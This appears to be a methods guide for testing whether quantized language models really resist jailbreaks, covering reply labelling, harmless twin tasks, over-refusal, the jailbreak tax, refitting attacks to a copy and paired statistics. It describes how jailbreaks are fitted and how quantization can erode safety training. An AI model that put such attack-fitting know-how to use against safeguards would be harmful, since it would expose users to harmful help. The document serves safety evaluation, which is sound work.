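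## How to test whether a fall is robustness

When attacks succeed less often on a two-bit copy than on the original, there are five likely explanations: the copy lost capability, the judge mislabelled its replies, the copy became more cautious about all requests, the attacks don't suit it, or it really is more robust. Several can be true at once. They predict different results on harmless tasks, at other precisions and against new attacks, so a tester can check them in order.

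The comparison should change only the precision and keep the prompts, length cap, number of attempts and software the same. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a four-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B in vLLM, a program for serving language models. Its accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks was 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. When they spot-checked the same copy in another program, the loss was much smaller, so a bug in vLLM, rather than the rounding, was probably the cause.

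### 1. Label every reply

Four labels are enough for most tests: refusal, useful compliance (help that would work), useless compliance (a failed attempt to help) and incoherent output. A person who doesn't know which copy produced each reply should label a sample by hand, so that the tester can estimate the judge's errors on each copy separately.

An agent's reply such as "I don't have access to email" looks like a refusal but only reports a missing ability. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal only when the model declines because the request is harmful or not allowed, and reports missing abilities separately. The distinction can matter a great deal. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), attacks on a system called DrugAgent succeeded only 1.3% of the time on average, but a phrase list found refusals in only 8.7%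 of replies, so roughly nine in ten replies were neither a success nor a recognised refusal.

The tester should then check how the quantized copy answers the prompts on which the attack worked against the original model. In the invented example of 200 prompts, there were 70 of these. Suppose the two-bit copy answered them with 15 useful replies, 6 refusals and 49 incoherent replies. Refusals could then account for at most 6 of the 55 lost successes.

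If the quantized copy has lost capability, attacks that used to succeed should now get incoherent or useless replies. If the copy is more cautious, the attacks don't suit it, or it is more robust, they should get refusals, and later steps have to separate those three explanations. If the judge was wrong, the hand labels should show no fall in attack success.

Sharp disagreement between two judges is another warning of judge error. Kadadekar flags any copy for which a phrase list and a model judge give refusal rates at least 20 percentage points apart. Llama-3.2-3B at Q2_K passes this check, with rates of 92.7% and 100%, but the full-precision original fails it, with rates of 76.4% and 100%. The apparent rise in refusals therefore depends on a doubtful figure for the original.

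Kadadekar also built a quick screen based on changes in the wording of refusals, such as their length and how varied their openings are. It flagged all ten copies whose refusal rate had fallen by at least ten points while quality stayed nearly intact, and it rated 23 of the 45 copies low-risk. Kadadekar tuned the screen on those same copies, so it may do worse on others. It could still help a tester with many copies decide which to label first.

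### Why coherent replies alone can mislead

Comparing only the coherent replies can be misleading. In the invented example, their success rate is 70/190 (37%) for the original and 20/50 (40%) for the copy, which makes the copy look about as likely to comply as the original.

But the 50 coherent replies aren't a random sample of the copy's 200. A refusal can be one short sentence, while useful instructions may run to several hundred words, so a damaged model has more chances to go wrong when it tries to help. Two very different copies could produce the same counts:

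| | Set out to help | Help came out coherent | Set out to refuse | Refusal came out coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More willing copy | 120 | 20 (17%) | 80 | 30 (38%) |
| Less willing copy | 50 | 20 (40%) | 150 | 30 (20%) |

Each copy gives 20 useful replies, 30 refusals and 150 incoherent replies. Useful replies therefore make up 40% of the coherent replies from both copies, even though one attempted to help with 60% of the requests and the other with 25%.

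Bounds are more honest. If s replies out of n are successes and u are incoherent, the share of requests that the model was willing to help with lies between

s / n and (s + u) / n

The lower bound counts every incoherent reply as an attempt to refuse, and the upper bound counts every one as an attempt to help. The bounds are 10% (20/200) and 85% (170/200) for the copy, and 35% and 40% for the original. The copy's range contains the original's, so we can't tell from these data whether the copy became more or less likely to try to help.

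The range is as wide as the share of incoherent replies. The upper bound would have to be below 35% to show that this copy had become less willing. With 20 successes, fewer than 50 of the 200 replies could be incoherent, and sampling error would lower that limit further. Reading the openings of the incoherent replies may narrow the range, since one that starts "I can't help with" would probably have been a refusal.

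The bounds concern willingness. There is no such doubt about how much help the attacker got, which was 20 useful replies, or 10%.

Success rates over valid outputs, which testers of prompt injection use, carry the same risk.

### 2. Run harmless twins

A harmless twin needs the same skills as a harmful task but has no harmful purpose. For a request to write a fraudulent invoice email, the twin might be a genuine payment reminder of the same length. For an agent task, the twin should need the same number and kind of tool calls. The twin should match the harmful task in length, format and difficulty because a damaged model fails more often on long or exacting tasks, so a short quiz would understate the damage.

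Some benchmarks already include harmless twins. According to *Membrane* (2026), a study of defences for agents, AgentHarm has one for each harmful task, but HarmBench doesn't. *Membrane* therefore used a language model to write a harmless request close in topic and style to each HarmBench request, and people checked the results. Requests that match in topic and style can still differ in difficulty, so a tester using such pairs should also compare the length of the answers and the number of steps.

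*Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that call tools, shows how to use the pairs. The models completed 2,733 of 3,300 harmless tasks, or 82.8%. The researchers then calculated a harmful rate for the cases in which ability was not in doubt:

harmful rate = harmful actions among pairs with the harmless task completed / all pairs with the harmless task completed

Excluding five models used to develop the scoring left 2,323 such pairs, and 11.2% of them ended in a harmful action. Gemini 3.1 Pro took no harmful action in the paired requests, and lack of ability is a poor explanation for that result because the model completed all 110 of its harmless tasks.

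A two-bit copy would complete mostly the easier twins, so the tester should calculate the original model's harmful rate on the pairs whose twins the copy completed. Otherwise the comparison has the same selection problem as comparing only coherent replies.

Twins also give a rough prediction of what lost capability alone would do:

expected ASR = original's ASR × (copy's twin completion / original's twin completion)

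Suppose the original model completes 80% of the harmless twin tasks and the quantized copy completes 50%. An ASR of 35% on the original should then fall to about 22% on the copy because of damage alone. If it falls to 10%, damage doesn't explain the other 12 points. This calculation assumes that damage affects harmful and harmless tasks in the same proportion, so the twins must be closely matched.

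Refusals still need to be counted separately. *SafeArena* (2025), a test of web agents, reports completion of harmful and safe tasks side by side and uses a separate judge to identify refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer harmful tasks than the other agents, partly because it refused 57.6% of the harmful tasks when asked directly.

### Harmless questions inside a jailbreak

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which complicates the comparison with twins. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Jailbreak Tax*, using questions with checkable answers. They made models refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, through either the system prompt or further training, and then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. Wrong answers are easier to detect in school mathematics than in instructions for a crime, where spotting an error takes an expert.

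They separated two quantities. One is how often the jailbreak gets an answer at all. The other is the share of those answers that are right, which they compared with the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Llama-3.1-70B normally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. PAIR reduced that accuracy by as much as 91%, to about 8%, while jailbreaks that showed the model many examples of compliance reduced it very little. How often a jailbreak got an answer poorly predicted how much accuracy the model lost.

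"The Jailbreak Tax" also tests a model's own safety training, using mathematics problems rewritten to be about subjects such as bombs (EvilMath). Because strange wording might itself cause errors, the paper uses a control in which the same problems are about unicorns and potions (UnicornMath), and keeps an EvilMath problem only if the model can solve its UnicornMath version. Some jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the EvilMath problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

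The tax may depend on how capable the model is. Nikolić and colleagues found that it was no smaller in a Llama model with 405 billion parameters than in one with 8 billion. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it fell clearly among Claude models, from about a third of normal performance in the weakest to under a tenth in the strongest. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best, which may partly explain why the two results differ.

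If weaker models do pay a higher tax, the same jailbreak could cost a two-bit copy more than it costs the original. Testers should therefore put the harmless twins inside the jailbreak too. In these invented figures, the copy looks much worse once they do:

| Harmless tasks completed | Original | Two-bit copy | Expected ASR for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 80% | 50% | 22% |
| Asked inside the jailbreak | 70% | 20% | 10% |

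An ASR of 10% suggests that the copy resisted some attacks when it is compared with plain twins, but lost capability accounts for the whole fall when the twins are inside the jailbreak. The tester should leave refused twins out of these completion rates and report them separately. If a checker looks for answers in a set format, the tester should also separate format errors from refusals, because a copy that can't keep to the format may look as if it refused.

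Testers can also compare a model with a copy that does not refuse, because *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) found that small code-writing models still failed far more often than larger ones after their refusals were gone.

### 3. Measure over-refusal

A quantized copy that has become more cautious will refuse more harmless requests, especially those that resemble the attacks. The test therefore needs both plain safe questions and harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. A tester who used only XSTest's plain questions would have missed the added caution in Kaya's four-bit Llama-3.2-3B.

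The two Qwen models in the same study changed in the opposite direction. The four-bit Qwen3-4B refused 8.6 points fewer of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, and the four-bit Qwen2.5-3B refused 6.4 points fewer of the plain safe questions, so a tester can't assume the direction of the change from another model.

If attack success falls but refusals of harmless requests don't rise, the quantized model may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or the attacks may not suit it. If refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together, the model has probably become more cautious overall, and a measure such as d′ or the odds of refusal can show whether it also got better at telling the two apart. A damaged model may give incoherent replies to harmless requests, and those should not count as refusals.

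### 4. Compare with an eight-bit copy and a smaller model

An eight-bit copy shows how much the results move when rounding does almost no damage. Even without rounding, 1.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed between right and wrong when Kübler and colleagues ran it twice with the same command. Changing the hardware or software raised that to as much as 2.8%. One eight-bit copy changed 8.7% of its answers with no significant loss of accuracy, because the changes cancelled out.

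If attack success falls nearly as much at eight bits as at two, extreme quantization is probably not the cause. The software may differ between the runs, or the saved attacks may have barely worked on the original model.

An eight-bit copy is also an imperfect baseline. Kaya's Q8_0 copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 2.8 percentage points less often than the original, though the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Using more than one eight-bit copy would give a better baseline.

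The other control is a smaller full-precision model from the same family that completes about as many harmless twins as the two-bit copy. If attacks on the smaller model fail as often as attacks on the copy, and for the same reasons, the copy's low ASR is what a tester would expect at that level of ability. If the smaller model is much easier to attack, lost capability is a weaker explanation.

Existing results for Llama-3.2 allow a crude version of this comparison. Singh and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter model at Q2_K defined 77% of their rare words, close to the 82% that the 1-billion model defined at full precision. In Kadadekar's tests, the phrase list flagged 92.7% of the larger model's Q2_K replies as refusals, and 93.6% of the smaller model's full-precision replies. So on these two measures, two-bit rounding made the larger model look much like the smaller one.

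The smaller model's low ASR came from recognised refusals, which depend on how Meta trained it, so it doesn't show that the copy's attacks failed for lack of ability. Different training is the main weakness of this control, and the tester should therefore compare the four reply labels as well as the ASR. A model with matched random errors in its weights avoids this problem, though it may be damaged in a different way from the copy.

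### 5. Restore precision in stages

If attacks fail because quantization damaged the model, repairing the damage should make them succeed again. A tester can check this by restoring the two-bit copy's layers to 16 bits a few at a time and running the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts at each stage.

Zhou and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B suggests what the capability curve might look like. With its first six layers at two bits, the model lost almost all the simple facts, and it recovered most of them only when just one layer was left at two bits. Zhou and colleagues did not attack these versions. If lost capability explains a fall in attack success, the attack success rate should rise at about the same stages as the model recovers the facts.

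Another method shrinks the rounding error instead of removing it from whole layers. With W for the original weights and E for the rounding error, the tester builds

W + aE

and moves a from 1 (the quantized copy) to 0 (the original). This keeps the pattern of the error while reducing its size. Moving up through the GGUF levels from Q2_K to Q8_0 is easier, but each level rounds the weights differently, so a change between levels could come from the new pattern.

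The closest real example is Kaya's test of the four-bit Llama-3.2-3B with the quantization error halved (a = 0.5). The model then predicted text almost as well as the original, but more than half of the fall in jailbreak compliance remained. This is evidence against lost capability as the cause of the fall in that copy.

A partly repaired copy can also have a higher ASR than the original model. If rounding has weakened refusals as well as ability, the repair may restore the ability to answer harmful requests before it restores refusals. That would be a serious warning about the two-bit copy, because a better quantization method could have the same effect.

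### 6. Refit the attacks

The tester now prepares new attacks on the copy, using as many attempts as on the original. Rerunning the saved prompts on the original is also worthwhile, because some will fail the second time if the model samples its replies.

If attack success fell only because the old attacks didn't suit the quantized copy, new attacks made for that copy should bring the attack success rate (ASR) back to about the original model's level. If the copy is more robust, the new attacks should still succeed less often than attacks on the original. If the copy has lost capability, the new attacks may reduce refusals without producing more useful help.

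The choice of judge matters here too, because it can change the measured success rate. Agnihotri and colleagues fitted an attack to a four-bit copy of Qwen3-4B and tested it on 426 requests that they had not used to prepare it. The copy's compliance rose from 46% to 80% when measured with a phrase list, but only from 44% to 46% when measured with a language-model judge. Most of the new successes counted by the phrase list were replies that no longer contained a refusal but gave no harmful help.

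Testers should use several kinds of attack, including at least one that doesn't need gradients. They should report the success rate of the most successful attack as well as the average, because a real attacker will choose whatever works best. A failed search is weak evidence of robustness if the same search also does poorly on models known to be easy to attack.

### 7. Use paired tests and repeated samples

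Both copies answer the same prompts, so the tester should compare the results prompt by prompt. Kaya's results for the 400 jailbreaks on Llama-3.2-3B make a convenient example:

| | Four-bit copy complied | Four-bit copy did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the prompts on which the two models differ. If rounding had no net effect, the 67 changes should split about evenly. With b for the prompts that worked only on the original and c for those that worked only on the copy, the test statistic is

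(b − c)² / (b + c) = (54 − 13)² / 67 = 25.1

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. When there are only a few changes, an exact version of the test is better. It calculates the probability of a split at least that uneven in the same number of fair coin tosses.

A statistically significant result shows that attack success changed, but not why. In the invented example, a split of 55 to 5 is almost impossible by chance, yet most of the lost successes became incoherent replies. The tester should run the same test on refusals, harmless twins and over-refusal.

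The number of prompts needed depends on how often the results change in either direction. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% threshold, comes to

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

where D is the share of prompts whose result changes and δ is the shift to be detected.

| Share of prompts that change | Prompts for a 10-point shift | Prompts for a 5-point shift |
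|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 110 | about 460 |
| 20% | about 150 | about 620 |
| 30% | about 230 | about 930 |

If answers change as often as they did in Kaya's test, nearly 17% of the time, a tester needs about 124 prompts to detect a 10-point shift when both models answer the same prompts. If each model answered a different set, the tester would need about 370 for each. A two-bit copy may change far more answers than a four-bit one, so 200 to 300 prompts is a safer plan. A tester who makes 20 comparisons and divides the 5% significance threshold among them needs nearly twice as many.

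Kotawala also warns about a common mistake with sample-size calculators. Comparing two models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results, requires a sample of 1,028. A user who takes the sample size that some popular calculators give for unpaired data and multiplies it by one minus the correlation gets 515, about half the required size.

To claim robustness, the tester also has to show that over-refusal and capability have not changed much, and a non-significant result doesn't show that. Kaya treats two copies as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies within five points of zero. By the same kind of calculation, the tester needs about 340 prompts for an 80% chance of passing that test if 10% of individual results change but the true shift is zero. Kaya's 210 harmless jailbreak-style requests would probably have been too few.

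Repeated samples matter when the model picks its words at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The label (refuse, partly comply or comply) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, the label changed between runs for 5% to 12% of requests, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

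For Llama-3.1-8B, a single reply matched the usual label 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen recommends testing one reply per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more above that. Prasad and Pal also found that outcomes varied more at higher temperatures. Compliance in Larsen's tests was lowest at temperature 1, but Larsen suggests the replies may have become less coherent rather than safer. The same might happen to a low-bit copy's replies.

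A tester who samples several replies to each prompt should average them by prompt first, then compare the averages across prompts. Counting every reply as an independent result would make the test seem more precise than it is.

### A score that gives broken output little credit

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, faced a similar problem with defences for open models. Some defences are meant to keep a model refusing after an attacker has edited its weights, and a defence can get a low harm score by breaking the model. The researchers compared seven defences, including their own, on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, with this score:

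score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original's MMLU)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that answer the question. The score uses the worst of the three middle measures, so a low rate of over-refusal can't offset gibberish. The last term lowers the score when the model loses knowledge but doesn't raise it for a gain.

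For Qwen2.5-7B, the results (with harm averaged over five attacks) included:

| Defence | Harm | Coherence | Directness | MMLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

AMRA would rank first on harm alone, but its combined score was worse than that of no defence because nearly half of its replies were incoherent or irrelevant. A defence called LAT reduced harm to 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B but refused 86% of harmless requests.

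In the invented example, the score would fall from about 0.62 for the original model (0.65 × 0.95) to at most 0.23 for the two-bit copy (0.90 × 0.25), even though the ASR fell from 35% to 10%.

A defence can still score well despite producing a good deal of broken text if it reduces harm enough. On Mistral-7B, a defence called RR had a coherence of only 0.62 but scored 0.58, more than twice the undefended model's 0.25. Readers also can't tell from a single number why harm fell, so testers should publish the score's components alongside it. When Brugere and colleagues scored each defence against its most damaging attack instead of the average, INSEP's score fell by 7%, compared with an average fall of 36%.

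### From results to a verdict

The tester should decide before looking at the results what counts as a fall, a rise or no change. The patterns then point to a verdict:

| Verdict | What replaced the lost successes | Harmless twins | Harmless requests in jailbreak style | New attacks fitted to the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost capability | Incoherent or useless replies | Fall in about the same proportion | Fewer useful answers, without a matching rise in refusals | Still get little useful help |
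| Judge error | Nothing, because hand labels show no fall | No change | No change | Work about as well as on the original, by hand labels |
| Added caution | Refusals | Little change, apart from some new refusals | More refusals | May work less often |
| Attack mismatch | Mostly refusals | No change | No change | Work about as well as on the original |
| Robustness | Refusals, or the user's task finished without following the injection | No change | No change | Still work less often |
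| Undetermined | Too many incoherent replies for useful bounds | Too few tasks, or a poor match | Too few requests | Not tried, or tried with a weak search |

A single result in the bottom row is enough to rule out a verdict of robustness, but it may not rule out the other verdicts. Gemma-7B's eight-bit SmoothQuant copy gave invalid replies 99.8% of the time and failed at ordinary instructions, so no new attacks are needed to show that it lost capability. The result for Kaya's four-bit Llama-3.2-3B fits added caution best, although nobody fitted attacks to that model. In the PAIR results on Vicuna-13B, about two-thirds of the fall fits attack mismatch, and the rest could be chance.

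More than one verdict can apply to the same copy. If a quantized copy fails on the twins, refuses less often, and has an attack success rate (ASR) that overshoots when precision is restored, it has lost both capability and safety training. Its low ASR before precision is restored hides the loss of safety training.

A report that a low-bit copy resists attacks better should give at least these numbers, for the original, an eight-bit copy and the low-bit copy:

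- the count of refusals, useful replies, useless replies and incoherent replies, with the bounds on willingness
- the number of prompts that worked on both models, only on the original, only on the copy and on neither
- completion of harmless twins, asked plainly and inside the jailbreak
- refusals of plain safe questions and of harmless requests in jailbreak style
- the ASR for old attacks and for attacks fitted to the copy, with the number of attempts for each
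- the judge's rates of missed and false successes on a hand-labelled sample from each model
- the quantization method, true bits per weight, group size, software, temperature, length cap and number of replies per prompt
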